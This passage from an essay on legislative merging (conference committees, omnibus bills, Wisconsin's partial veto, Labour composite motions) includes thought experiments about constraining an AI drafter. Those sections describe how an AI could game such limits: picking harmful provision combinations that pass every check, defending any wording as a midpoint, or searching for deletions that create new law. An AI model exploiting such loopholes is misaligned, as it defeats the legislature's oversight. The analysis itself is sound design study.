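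Another of his cases concerns the limit on how much of the country one company's television stations could reach. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, raised it from 35 percent to 45 percent. The House passed a spending bill that kept the limit at 35. The Senate Appropriations Committee copied the House's wording, and its chairman said that this took the issue out of conference. The full Senate separately voted to overturn the FCC's whole decision. The conference report set the limit at 39 percent, which allowed two companies, Viacom and News Corporation, to keep every station they had. Neither house had voted for any figure above 35, although 39 looks like a compromise because it lies between 35 and 45.

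The same report dropped a measure against new federal rules on overtime pay. This is a weaker example of defying both houses, though Grossman treats it as equal, because only the Senate had passed the measure, as an amendment. The House had narrowly rejected a similar measure and later voted only to instruct its conferees to accept the Senate's. Such instructions do not bind conferees, who may drop a provision that only one house has passed.

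Both houses still vote on the committee's report, as defenders of the process can point out. The report with the 39 percent limit passed the House by 242 votes to 176 and the Senate by 65 to 28, so a majority in each house preferred it to nothing. But it also combined several bills that funded the government, so members could not reject the new limit without rejecting the money. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate's Democrats, said they were not going to shut the government down over it.

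A vote also means less when members have not read the text. In 2003 House members had twelve hours to read a report of more than 1,500 pages. Some who voted for the tobacco tax break learned of it only later. In November 2004 an aide to Senator Kent Conrad found a clause in a 3,000-page report that would have let the chairmen of both appropriations committees, or anyone they chose, see any person's tax returns. Another aide had inserted it without the senior conferees' knowledge, and the House had already approved the report. The Senate passed the report only after the leaders of both houses promised to remove the clause in a separate bill.

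Grossman picked these cases to support an argument and did not count how many provisions in conference reports were new. But the Congressional Research Service also found in 2021 that conferees often included provisions that were entirely new or otherwise outside the scope. Its 2026 guide, however, describes House conferees as usually trying to stay within their authority.

Grossman proposed letting such provisions stand but giving them less force. Courts would compare the law with the two versions that went to conference and read narrowly any provision that was not in both. This would discourage late additions without requiring anyone to catch them before the vote.

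### Fewer than five conferences per Congress

Conference committees are now rare. There were 66 in the Congress of 1995–96, according to Roll Call's *Conference calls a rare occurrence* (2022), and fewer than five per Congress in recent years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final* for 2025 lists a single bill in conference, on spending for military construction and veterans. Its *House Calendars for March 9, 2026* still listed no bills that had come through a conference.

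Congress now merges bills mostly without conference committees. Leaders or committees negotiate a text, and one house sends it to the other as an amendment. Roll Call's *This week defense authorization deal headlines floor action in Congress* (2025) describes the December 2025 defense bill as the product of an informal conference process, which left out a large housing package under discussion. *House clears housing, disaster relief bills* (Quiñones, 2026) reports that the housing law the House approved in June 2026 came from long negotiations between one committee of each house. The scope rule does not apply to amendments between the houses, so most merged laws now need no waiver from it.

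### An AI with a conferee's powers

Suppose an AI has to merge House and Senate housing bills under the same limits, which it cannot waive. Each bill has twenty provisions, and the two agree on twelve. The AI could not change those twelve or add a new subject. For each of the other eight, it could take either house's version, which gives 2^8, or 256, possible laws. If the bills agreed on nothing, there would be about a million. The AI therefore has fewer choices when the houses agree on more, and the ban on changing agreed text protects what both majorities wanted.

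Only two of the 256 laws are bills that a house passed. The AI would therefore be generating policy if it chose any of the other 254, even though every provision in them had won a majority in at least one house. If harms add across provisions and none is below zero, the hidden harm of any of these laws is at most the sum of the two bills' hidden harms, or twice their average, by the same proof as for the ten bills. The bound still holds if a law uses a figure between the two houses' figures, as long as that figure is no more harmful than the worse of the two. The bridge did not meet this condition.

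The limits would not stop the AI from combining one bill's automatic approval of building applications with the other's cut in planning staff. Each provision is one house's position, so both are within range, and the combined law would pass every check even though it approves applications no one has read.

A simple program could confirm that the AI had left agreed text unchanged and kept each figure in its range. But it takes judgment to decide whether a rewritten rent rule lies between two others, and an AI that argues well could defend almost any wording as a midpoint. If it could also write a substitute for the whole bill, it would have nearly as much freedom as an AI that drafts a new bill on a set subject. A legislature that wanted the range to constrain the AI would have to limit it to settling figures and choosing between existing provisions.

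How much the range restricts the AI also depends on the bills that define it. In Congress there are two, each passed by a majority of one house. With ten bills from ten groups of members, the range for any figure would run from the lowest to the highest, and one extreme bill could widen it. If nine bills gave the enforcement office between $10 million and $20 million and the tenth gave it $500 million, the AI could choose $400 million. A group that knew which policies the AI would score highly could submit an extreme bill to bring them within the range. The legislature could prevent this by drawing the range only from bills that had already won a majority, but it would then have to hold those votes before the AI began.

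## Riders and omnibus laws in the US Congress

Congress now does most of its merging outside conference committees, often by adding measures to bills that are likely to pass anyway. A rider is a provision added to a bill that it may have little or nothing to do with. An omnibus bill combines many measures, often unrelated, into one text with one final vote. The Congressional Research Service counted 27 substantive provisions, on subjects from children's online privacy to fisheries, in an omnibus spending bill passed in 1998. Omnibus bills seem to have been most common in the 1980s, when they made up about a fifth of major legislation, according to the political scientist Glen Krutz. Most state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject, but Congress has no such rule.

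Riders and omnibus bills are both forms of bundling, and they constrain the president as well as Congress, because the president cannot veto single provisions.

### How a bundle passes measures that would fail alone

Suppose a legislature has nine members, three from each of three regions. Each region wants a housing project that gives 5 points to each of its own members and takes 2 points from every other member. If the members vote on each project separately, each loses six to three. If one bill contains all three, every member gains 5 points and loses 4, a net gain of 1, so the bill passes unanimously.

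The same method can also do harm. Suppose each project takes 3 points from each outsider instead of 2, and the bill contains only the first two regions' projects. The six members from those regions each gain 5 points from their own project and lose 3 from the other, so they vote yes. The other three members lose 6 points each. The bill passes six to three, although the supporters' net gains total 12 points and the opponents' losses total 18.

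Whether a rider passes depends largely on how badly members want the bill that carries it. If a spending bill fails, parts of the government may shut down. A member who rates the harm of a shutdown at 10 points will accept a rider whose harm she rates at 3, or even 9, to avoid it. Legislators whose proposals can't pass on their own therefore look for a "must-pass" bill to carry them.

The House can bundle measures without voting separately on whether to join them. In 1996 it passed, in separate votes, a popular tax cut and an increase in the minimum wage that most of the Republican majority opposed. A special rule joined the two into one bill before it went to the Senate, without adding anything to what the House had approved. President Clinton eventually signed the bill. Meinke counts about 40 such rules since then.

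### Finding bills inside other bills

Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and only about 300 become law under their own numbers. But the text of an unsuccessful bill often turns up in a successful one. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, called bills that became law this way "hitchhikers" and counted them among more than 92,000 bills from 1993 to 2014. They used software to look for the wording of one bill inside another, much as plagiarism detectors do. They then sorted the bills into those that became law on their own, those that became law inside another bill, and those that did not become law.

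The three researchers report in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that about half of all the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers. Counting these bills doubles the number of members who can claim at least one success. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. One reason is that the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a senator's tax proposal can pass only inside a House bill.

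The count includes only complete bills that became law in the same Congress in which members introduced them. It leaves out bills that Congress copied in part and bills whose text returned in a later Congress. The researchers acknowledge both gaps, and one of their examples shows why partial copying matters. Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed a car safety bill that stalled in committee. The committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, then introduced his own bill with much of Ribicoff's language and steered it into law in 1966. Text matching also cannot detect a proposal that someone reworded. It doesn't reveal failed attempts either, as Vick (2022) points out in *Away from the Floor*. Nobody knows how many members tried to get a proposal into a larger bill and failed.

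*Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough and Preece 2024) compares sections instead of whole bills to try to catch partial copying. It searches 911,711 sections of House bills from 1989 to 2015 for matches within the same Congress and in later ones. Its measure divides the text two sections share by their combined text, counting shared text once, and a score above 0.35 is treated as a probable match. If the software counts single words, two sections of 100 different words each match when they share 60 (60/140, or 0.43) but not when they share 50 (50/150, or 0.33). The method found 17,013 cases of text from an unsuccessful bill reappearing in another member's bill, though many of those bills also failed. On average, a House member sponsored 0.4 laws per Congress and contributed text to another 0.24.

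Their measure also ignores word order, a weakness they acknowledge. "The office shall approve the application unless the inspector objects" contains the same words as "the inspector shall approve the application unless the office objects", so the two would score a perfect 1. A legislature that used this measure to check that an AI had kept to human wording could miss a major change of meaning.

### Parts that members oppose and a whole that nobody proposed

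Critics of bundling object that it makes members vote for things they would otherwise reject. People who assemble these packages describe this as a normal part of the work. *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson 2023) draws on 2019 interviews with ten of them, mostly current or former congressional staff. An aide to the House committee on natural resources explained that a package needs the agreement of four people: the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each house. Each begins by naming one large item that must be included in return for agreeing to the rest, even if the other three oppose it. They then trade smaller items, many with bipartisan support.

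The result can be a law that no member ever introduced. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, began as seven pages on mortgage help for military personnel and ended as about 900 pages on health care. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) used an early version of the text-matching method to compare each section of the final law with sections of other bills from the same Congress, and found hundreds of connections. Although no Republican voted for the law, Republicans had first proposed many of its provisions, including a major one on transparency about who owns and runs nursing homes.

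Someone who writes a provision may therefore reject the law that contains it. The Republicans may have objected to the rest of the law, or they may not have wanted to give a Democratic president a victory. Either way, the fact that they wrote some of the provisions does not show that they thought the parts would work well together.

The Affordable Care Act may not be typical. Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark laws back to the first versions proposed in Congress. He found that members had built these laws in very different ways, even when the bills were of a similar type, according to the abstract reprinted in *Governments Are Instituted* (Lewis, 2025).

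### Bundling as a way in for junior members

Bundling also gives members who could not pass a bill of their own a chance to get their proposals enacted. Party and committee leaders control most debate time and tend to keep it for their own bills. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson found that sponsors of hitchhikers were much more likely than sponsors of other enacted bills to belong to the minority party or to hold no leadership post.

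This narrows the majority's advantage but does not remove it. Vick regrouped the same data so that each case was one House member in one Congress. Majority-party members got at least one hitchhiker enacted in 845 of 2,586 cases (33 percent), compared with 368 of 2,191 (17 percent) for minority-party members. In both parties, moderates were more likely to succeed than members with more extreme views.

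Two studies disagree on whether women are more likely than men to get their text into other members' bills. Vick found no significant difference in either party. Eatough and Preece found that women were much more likely to do so than men in similar positions, by a margin about as large as the majority party's advantage over the minority. The results may differ because only Eatough and Preece counted partial copying and copying across Congresses, but the two studies also covered different years and controlled for different factors.

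Reynolds and Hanson make the fullest defense of omnibus laws. They identified 235 measures unrelated to spending in the omnibus spending laws of 2007 to 2016. Members had already introduced some version of 94 percent of these measures as a separate bill. The other measures, about 14, had never appeared in any bill. In four of the five Congresses, the majority party's share of the 235 measures was somewhat lower than its share of all laws, and committee leaders' share was generally lower too.

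Many add-ons deal with small problems that matter a great deal to a few people. One bill helped Louisiana homeowners who lacked clear title to their land because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. Congress used to pass such bills one at a time with little controversy, until a handful of senators began to block them. A 2017 spending law rescued a failing health plan for retired coal miners, some of whom had been notified by letter that they would lose their benefits. An aide who worked on the measure told Reynolds and Hanson that staff in the office were always looking for a larger bill to attach it to.

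Committees also check most add-ons before party leaders accept them. A former leadership aide said that provisions were added almost only when the responsible committee agreed. Committee staff have reason to be careful, because a bad provision embarrasses their chair and may lose the package votes. Reynolds and Hanson conclude that leaders act more as "traffic cops" than as policymakers.

This conclusion relies heavily on the accounts of people who assemble the packages and may be inclined to defend them. Party leaders still make the final choice, and nobody can check whether they chose fairly because no list exists of the measures they turned down. The study also excluded riders that restrict how agencies spend their money, which are often among the more contentious provisions. The add-ons had received fewer hearings and committee votes than major laws from the same years. They were also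 somewhat more partisan than laws in general. On a scale from 0, where all of a bill's cosponsors come from one party, to 1, where they are evenly split, add-ons averaged 0.32 and all laws 0.38. Krutz, who studied a wider range of omnibus bills, found that majority-party members were more likely to get their bills included.

There is good evidence that many members write the parts of omnibus laws, but the evidence is weaker on whether anyone examines the parts together. According to the interviews, each committee checks the measures on its own subject. If one committee cleared the automatic approval of building applications and another cleared the cut in planning staff, the combination could still get through even if each committee did its job well.

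### The 2025 limit on state AI laws

In 2025 the Senate voted separately on one provision of a very large bill, so support for the provision can be compared with support for the whole bill. The bill was President Trump's main tax and spending bill that year, and it was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The House version contained a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the bill in May without a separate floor vote on the AI provision. The vote was 215 to 214, so the bill would have failed if one member had switched from yes to no. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted yes, said afterward that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no because of it.

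Reconciliation bills are supposed to deal only with the budget, so supporters in the Senate turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and add exemptions, but she later withdrew. Under the rules for reconciliation, senators can force votes on amendments even after debate time has run out. Blackburn proposed an amendment to strike the provision, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Senator Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

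Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Tillis voted against it, so all fifty senators who voted for the bill had voted against the AI provision a few hours earlier. Without the separate vote, if the same fifty had still supported the bill, they would have passed a ban that none of them was willing to support by itself. The record would have shown only that they voted for a bill that cut taxes and limited state AI laws.

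The 99 votes probably overstate the opposition. Cruz voted to strike the provision once its defeat was clear, and other supporters may have done the same. The vote still shows that the provision could not pass openly on its own.

Separate votes are only a partial remedy, because they can also produce a package that nobody chose, as in the paradox of multiple elections. The Senate largely avoided this problem by voting on the provision first and the whole bill afterward, so senators knew what remained in the bill when they cast their final votes.

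### Written by people or assembled by people

People write the provisions of an omnibus law and decide which ones to combine. An AI that bundled human measures would keep the human wording but decide for itself what belongs together. Ten measures on different subjects can form 1,013 bundles of two or more, and the AI could choose any of them without writing new text.

*The Landscape of Lawmaking* (2024) treats bills as vehicles and the policies inside them as the real substance of lawmaking. This view offers a way to defend an AI that joins provisions. If a human proposal is a provision rather than a bill, the AI is only choosing several human proposals at once.

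This defense works if a bundle's hidden harm is the sum of its measures' hidden harms and none of those is negative, because the tenfold limit on hidden harm then covers any bundle of the ten measures. It fails when measures interact.

Having people assemble omnibus laws helps with interactions between provisions even when they miss a bad combination, because the quantilizer's guarantee already allows for their mistakes. The guarantee does not allow for a bundle that only an AI would put together, so the restriction on the AI relies on people having assembled the whole policy, not just written its parts.

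An AI that can only choose among human proposals could still choose a 2,000-page omnibus bill that none of the negotiators had read in full. But each negotiator could have refused to sign it, and the staff who cleared its parts expected to be held responsible for mistakes. If an AI combined the same measures itself, the final vote might be the only check left.

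## Wisconsin's partial veto: new law made by deletion alone

The US president has to accept or reject a bundle as a whole, but most state governors can strike single items from a spending bill. Wisconsin's governor can also strike single words, digits and punctuation marks, but can add only a smaller sum of money in place of a larger one. Wisconsin's governors have used deletion to enact policies that no legislator had proposed. An AI could do the same if a legislature let it delete text but not write it, even if the legislature expected it only to remove things from human proposals.

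### How "2024–25" became "2425"

Wisconsin limits the combined amount each school district may collect from general state aid and property taxes. In 2023 Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, asked the Republican-led legislature to raise this limit by $350 per pupil in the first year, $650 in the second, and the rate of inflation after that. The legislature agreed to $325 in each of the two years and nothing afterward, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounted in *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025).

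The budget bill applied the increase "for the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Evers signed the bill but struck parts of this phrase. The table shows his deletions one at a time.

| Deletion | Text that remains |
|---|---|
| None (the bill as passed) | for the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year |
| The first "the" | for 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year |
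| "24 school year and the" | for 2023–2024–25 school year |
| "20" | for 2023–24–25 school year |
| The second hyphen | for 2023–2425 school year |
| "school year" | for 2023–2425 |

Every remaining character came from the legislature's bill, in its original order, but the increase now ran for 402 years instead of two. A district that used all of it every year would collect $130,650 more per pupil by 2425, compared with $650 more under the legislature's version. (Inflation will probably make $325 a trivial sum long before then.)

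Republican candidates said the veto raised property taxes for 400 years. WXPR's *Learn more about the three Wisconsin constitutional amendments* (2026) calls this incorrect because local school boards decide how much of the allowed increase to use. However, most boards have historically taxed up to the limit.

### A remedy for bundled bills

The power began as a response to omnibus bills, according to *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto* (Champagne, Duros and Kasper, 2019), a history from the state's Legislative Reference Bureau. In 1911 the legislature began combining spending measures it had previously passed one by one. Two years later Governor Francis McGovern complained that four-fifths of nearly $25 million in spending had reached him in such bills. Some contained as many as a hundred items, and they arrived too late in the session for the legislature to pass replacements.

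In 1930, 62 percent of voters backed an amendment to the state constitution that let governors approve spending bills "in whole or in part". Philip La Follette, who was running for governor, said the change smacked of dictatorship. He was elected the same day the amendment passed and became the first governor to use the new power.

The senator behind the amendment had asked for a power to veto "items", as governors had in other states. The drafting file contains no explanation for the change to "part". In 1935 the state's supreme court ruled that governors could strike even text that did not appropriate money, as long as "a complete, entire, and workable law" remained. In 1988 the court added that the result must be germane to the subject of the deleted text.

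Both tests apply only to the law that remains, regardless of whether anyone proposed it. Suppose a spending bill provides that an agency "may not evict tenants without a hearing". If the governor strikes the word "not", the agency may evict tenants without a hearing. The new sentence is complete, workable and on the same subject, so it passes both tests. The two versions are also almost identical by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

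### From paragraphs to single letters

From 1935 to 1967 no governor vetoed more than two provisions in a budget bill, but in 1991 Governor Tommy Thompson vetoed 457. Over the same period governors went from striking whole paragraphs to striking words, digits and finally letters. Most of the examples below come from Champagne and colleagues.

| Year | What the legislature passed | What the veto left | Ban that followed |
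|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $25 million in highway bonds | $5 million | None |
| 1975 | A share of "not less than 50%" for joint tourism advertising | "less than 50%" | None |
| 1983 | Five sentences with 121 words | One sentence with 22 words | 1990 |
| 2005 | A passage of 752 words | A new sentence with 20 words | 2008 |
| 2017 | A one-year ban on certain school taxes | A ban for 1,001 years | None |
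| 2023 | A two-year rise in school revenue limits | A rise for 402 years | 2026 |

In 1983 Governor Tony Earl struck letters inside words to spell new ones, creating a sentence that sent certain appeals about waste disposal to the courts instead of a state commission. People called this the "Vanna White veto", after the game-show host who turns over letters to reveal a phrase. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1988 by four votes to three, but in 1990 voters prohibited governors from creating a new word by striking letters.

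A governor who can strike individual letters from a long bill can write almost anything. Suppose the bill's letters come in random order, with their usual frequencies in English. The governor spells out a chosen sentence by reading through the bill, keeping each letter as it is needed and striking the rest. A letter that makes up a share p of English text is needed a share p of the time, and the governor has to read 1/p letters on average to find it. Each letter of the alphabet therefore adds p × 1/p = 1 to the average wait, which comes to 26 letters. A sentence of 100 letters would take about 2,600 letters of bill, or roughly a page.

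After 1990, governors could still build sentences out of whole words. In 2005, Governor Jim Doyle kept 20 of 752 words to form a sentence that moved $427 million from the transportation fund to the state's general fund, which then helped pay for schools. There are about 10^39 ways to keep 20 of 752 words in their original order. Nearly all are nonsense, but Doyle needed only one that made sense. Critics called this the "Frankenstein veto", and in 2008, 71 percent of voters approved a ban on combining parts of two or more sentences into a new one. Governors could still delete words and digits within a single sentence, as Evers did in 2023.

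### The 2025 ruling

In April 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Evers's veto by four votes to three. The two taxpayers who had challenged it argued first that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years. They relied on a 1995 case in which the court let a governor cross out $350,000 and write in $250,000, partly because the smaller sum was part of the larger one. Three justices in the 2025 majority replied that this reasoning applied only when a governor writes in a new sum for an appropriation. The fourth, Rebecca Dallet, replied that under the court's earlier cases a governor approves "part" of a bill whenever the veto leaves a complete and workable law. The court had already upheld vetoes that reversed a bill's effect, including one that made optional local referendums mandatory.

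The taxpayers also argued that 2425 was a new word, which the 1990 amendment prohibits. The majority answered that the amendment mentions letters and words but not digits. The number "10", unlike the word "ten", contains no letters. Justice Jill Karofsky wrote for the majority that a 400-year change was "significant and attention-grabbing", but that the constitution does not limit how far a veto may change policy.

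Justice Brian Hagedorn argued in dissent that a veto is a power to reject proposals, not to create them. In his view, a governor may reject some of the policies in a spending bill, but any policy that becomes law must be one the legislature passed. He accused the majority of treating a bill as "alphanumeric ingredients" from which the governor can make any law.

He also objected that the ruling reverses the usual roles by letting the governor write law that the legislature then has to stop. An override takes two-thirds of the members present in each house, so just over a third of those present in one house can keep a policy that neither house passed. The state senate voted to override Evers's veto, but the assembly declined to vote on it. The legislature last overrode a partial veto in 1985, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (2025).

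The ruling is weaker support for such vetoes than it seems, because the taxpayers accepted that this one met the existing tests and did not ask the court to overrule its earlier cases. Dallet said she was open to reconsidering those cases. Godar (2025) points out in *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2024-25 Term Review and 2025-26 Preview* that, counting her and the three dissenters, at least four of the seven justices seemed willing to narrow the power. The court had tried to do so in 2020, when it struck down three of four vetoes by Evers, including one that had turned a fund for replacing school buses into a fund for alternative fuels. But the justices could not agree on a reason, so the decision set no precedent.

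Briffault (2024), a law professor who has compared such vetoes across the states, offered the court a way to separate rejecting from rewriting in *Non-Party Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Richard Briffault*. A governor must send the rejected part of a bill back to the legislature to reconsider, so Briffault argued that this part should be something legislators could have considered in the first place. Evers rejected "the 24 school year and the 20− school year", which nobody could sensibly debate or vote on.

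This test would also rule out the deletion of "not" from the eviction rule. But it doesn't limit how much a permitted deletion may change a law. Briffault accepted that the legislature could at least arguably reconsider a two-year time limit. If Evers had struck the whole phrase about school years, his veto might have passed the test, and the increase would have had no end date.

### The amendment of November 2026

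Republican legislators responded to the 400-year veto with a constitutional amendment that prohibits governors from using the partial veto to impose or raise a tax or fee, or to "authorize" anyone else to do so. The word "authorize" matters because Evers had only allowed school districts to collect more. The official explanation in the Village of Somers' *Notice of Referendum Election* (2026) confirms that the ban covers vetoes that let local governments raise taxes.

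Voters approved the amendment on November 3, 2026, by 50.7 to 49.3 percent, according to WXPR's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means*. The amendment does not undo the 400-year increase, but the legislature could still end the increase with an ordinary law.

Sterling Knoche, a lawyer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told WXPR that the two earlier amendments restricted the technical form of a veto, while this one restricts its purpose. Governors may therefore still use Evers's method on other subjects. If a spending bill funded housing inspections for "the 2027–28 fiscal year and the 2028–29 fiscal year", the same deletions would change the dates to "2027–2829". The amendment would not have stopped the 1,001-year veto of 2017, because Governor Scott Walker used it to prolong a ban on raising taxes.

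Each of the three amendments followed a veto that the earlier text allowed, and prohibited little more than that kind of veto. Some legislators had proposed a broader rule, under which governors could strike only entire sections of a bill or reduce the sums in it. That rule would have stopped governors from rewriting sentences on any subject, but it did not reach the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin Limit Governor's Partial Veto Power to Entire Bill Sections Amendment (2027)*.

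A ban on certain effects can also be harder to apply than a ban on certain edits. Anyone can see whether a governor has joined two sentences, but what counts as increasing a fee is less obvious. The one veto that survived the 2020 case struck two cuts in vehicle fees from a bill and kept two increases. Drivers paid more than the legislature had intended, although the governor did not raise any fee above the level in existing law or in the bill. The new amendment does not make clear whether a governor may still do this.

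If a legislature gave an AI the power to delete text, prohibiting each abuse as it appeared would work even less well than it has in Wisconsin. Governors there had the partial veto for 43 years before one struck a single digit, and another ten passed before one struck letters. An AI could search for every useful deletion in the first bill it received. Wisconsin's bans also came three to seven years after the vetoes that provoked them, because two successive legislatures have to approve a constitutional amendment before voters can.

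### Undoing what the legislature joined

Defenders of the partial veto argue it checks the legislature's power to bundle, because a governor who could only accept or reject a whole budget would usually have to accept its riders too. The court has said the governor's power to take a spending bill apart is as broad as the legislature's power to put it together.

Legislators can also avoid the partial veto by keeping policy out of spending bills. The court confirmed this unanimously in 2025, in a case about a literacy program. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor’s Partial Veto Authority*, explains that the bill created accounts for the program but put no money in them. The governor could therefore veto only the whole bill.

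This is a good argument for letting a governor separate measures, but it does not justify the 400-year veto. Evers used that veto to extend the school increase, not to separate the increase from an unrelated measure the legislature had attached to it.

Defenders' better argument is that the line is hard to draw. Every partial veto changes policy, even one that removes a whole rider, because the remaining law differs from the one both houses passed. Briffault agrees, and would have courts leave close cases to the governor and the legislature. But in 1978 the court went much further and allowed any workable result the legislature could have passed itself. An AI under that rule would have almost no limits, because a legislature can pass almost anything.

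Some defenders care more about what the veto achieves. Democratic legislators said Evers had no other choice because Republicans would not fund schools adequately, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *‘400-Year Veto’ Fight Heads To Wisconsin Voters In November* (2026). The head of the state's League of Women Voters told Isthmus (2026), a Madison newspaper, that the partial veto helps pass legislation when the parties share power. But Walker used the same power to extend a limit on school taxes for a thousand years, so people who like one governor's partial vetoes may dislike another's.

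### Striking whole items

Forty-four states give their governors an item veto, which generally lets them strike or reduce a sum of money but not rewrite the text around it. Minnesota, Alaska and Virginia limit the veto to a sum and its purpose. The constitutions of five other states use the word "part", as Wisconsin's does, but none of their courts has read it as broadly. New Mexico's supreme court requires governors to remove a whole item or part, and forbids them to create legislation "by selective deletions".

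Under New Mexico's rule, an AI could remove whole provisions from a housing bill, but it could not delete "not" from a sentence or combine digits from two years to make a third. Each remaining provision would mean what its sponsors wrote. With twenty provisions, the AI could still produce about a million laws, and some could be dangerous, such as one that keeps automatic approval of building applications but removes the provision for staff to review them.

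Iowa's courts help with this problem by barring a governor from striking a condition on an appropriation without also striking the money, so a safeguard and the spending it controls stay together. Wisconsin's court suggested in 1935 that governors similarly could not strike text essential to the parts they kept, but it abandoned the idea in 1978.

A legislature could apply the same principle to an AI by having sponsors mark which provisions depend on one another and requiring the AI to keep or strike those provisions together. The rule would protect the staffing provision only if the sponsors had noticed that automatic approval depended on it.

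## Labour Party composite motions: merging texts without adding words

The UK Labour Party lets people make a new policy by cutting and rearranging other people's texts, but unlike a Wisconsin governor using a partial veto, they need the authors' agreement. The party's annual conference votes on motions from local constituency parties and affiliated organizations, mostly trade unions. Before the debate, delegates merge motions on the same subject into a single text, called a composite.

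The Labour Party's *Conference Arrangements Committee Report 1 to Conference 2025* (2025) describes how officials sorted that year's motions into 46 subjects. Delegates from local parties then voted to choose seven subjects for debate, and delegates from affiliated organizations chose another seven. The same evening, each organization with a motion on a chosen subject could send one or two delegates to a meeting to agree on a composite motion and choose two people to present it.

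A composite motion "must only be drawn from the words used in the various motions" on its subject. Delegates may leave text out, but they may not use the wording of an organization that has no delegate in the room unless that organization made arrangements beforehand.

Others may attend, including the party leader, the leader's staff, the party's senior spokespeople on the subject, and its policy staff. A member of the Conference Arrangements Committee, which runs the agenda, chairs the meeting.

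### One text with two meanings: Brexit in 2018

In September 2018 the Conservative government was negotiating Britain's departure from the European Union, and many Labour members wanted a second referendum. Local parties sent 151 motions on Brexit to the conference, according to Maguire (2018), in *How will Labour conference decide its policy on a second Brexit referendum?*

About 300 people met at around 6 p.m. to merge the motions, and they finished near midnight. Watts (2018), in *The angry union boss, the archaic rules, the coffee breath*, reconstructed the evening from attendees' accounts. The leadership brought a six-page draft assembled from more than 150 sections of the submitted motions, each marked with the organization it came from. Only a few lines at the end dealt with a referendum. Under these lines, Labour would decide what to do next if it could not get a general election,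 and a public vote would be one of the options.

Manuel Cortes, the head of a transport union, offered a two-page alternative that committed Labour to a public vote if there was no election. The rules required consensus rather than a vote, and delegates spent part of the evening arguing about what "consensus" meant. Keir Starmer, then Labour's spokesperson on Brexit, eventually produced a compromise based on Cortes's text that called for keeping open the option of "a public vote on the terms of Brexit".

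Those last five words suggested a choice between ways of leaving, with no option to stay. Delegates who wanted that option objected, and the meeting struck the words. The final text committed Labour to "support all options remaining on the table, including campaigning for a public vote". Unlike the US Congress, Labour has no rule against broadening a text by deletion, and this deletion allowed a policy that the longer sentence seemed to exclude.

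The next morning John McDonnell, the party's finance spokesperson, told reporters that a referendum should be about the government's deal, not staying in the EU. Starmer then told the conference that nobody was ruling out an option to remain, as The Conversation's *Labour’s vote changes the Brexit debate* recounts. Delegates passed the motion overwhelmingly, according to DW's *Labour votes for option of second Brexit referendum* (2018).

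The wording left other questions open besides the referendum. Prospect's *Labour conference and the Brexit dark arts* (2018) pointed out that the leadership could decide when an election had become impossible, and that an option can stay on the table without anyone taking it up. The article also recalled an energy debate at the Trades Union Congress, a federation of unions that also uses composites. An engineering union proposed the composite with a speech supporting nuclear power, and the miners' leader, Arthur Scargill, seconded it with a speech against nuclear power.

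Agreement on a text therefore does not necessarily show agreement on a policy. The 2018 delegates still disagreed about the policy when they agreed on a sentence, and they left the leadership to choose between its two readings.

### Two texts instead of one: 2019

A year later the same method failed on the two most popular subjects. LabourList, a news site that covers the party, reported that delegates working on the Green New Deal, a program of public investment to cut carbon emissions, met for five and a half hours on Saturday and four on Sunday. They still could not agree on a deadline. The Brexit meeting split over whether Labour should promise to campaign to remain in the EU. In both cases the conference received rival composites and voted on each.

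The two climate texts, both printed in the Labour Party's *Conference Arrangements Committee Report 4 to Conference 2019* (2019), differ on the target date for net zero. They share whole passages, including a call for "public ownership of energy, creating an integrated, democratic system". One would have Labour "work towards a path to net zero carbon emissions by 2030". The other has nearly the same sentence but replaces the date with a reference to the advice of the UN's climate panel. The GMB, a union that represents energy workers, strongly opposed the 2030 date.

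Even supporters of the bolder text compromised during the merging, changing "zero" to "net zero" to attract more unions, according to LabourList's *Labour conference commits party to 2030 net-zero carbon target* (2019). The added word allows emissions to continue if an equal amount of carbon is removed from the air.

Delegates passed both climate motions, and the party announced that it supported both. The two do not strictly contradict each other, but passing both left it unclear how firmly Labour was committed to 2030. Delegates passed rival motions again in 2021, when one composite called for public ownership of energy companies and another, from the GMB, called for "public and alternative forms of ownership" and new nuclear plants. LabourList's *Labour for a Green New Deal policy motion backed by conference* (2021) reported that the GMB's motion passed with 59.21 percent of the vote.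 Falling back to rival texts makes the debate clearer, but it may not settle the question if delegates can approve each text separately.

The conference rejected the motion to campaign for remaining and passed its rival. More than 50 local parties had proposed the Remain motion and only eight had proposed the rival, according to *Brexit Composite* (2019), published by Another Europe Is Possible, a group that campaigned for the Remain motion. Unions hold half the votes at the conference, and most of them backed the leadership. The chair first announced that the Remain motion had passed, then that it had failed, and refused to order an exact count.

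### Officials in the room

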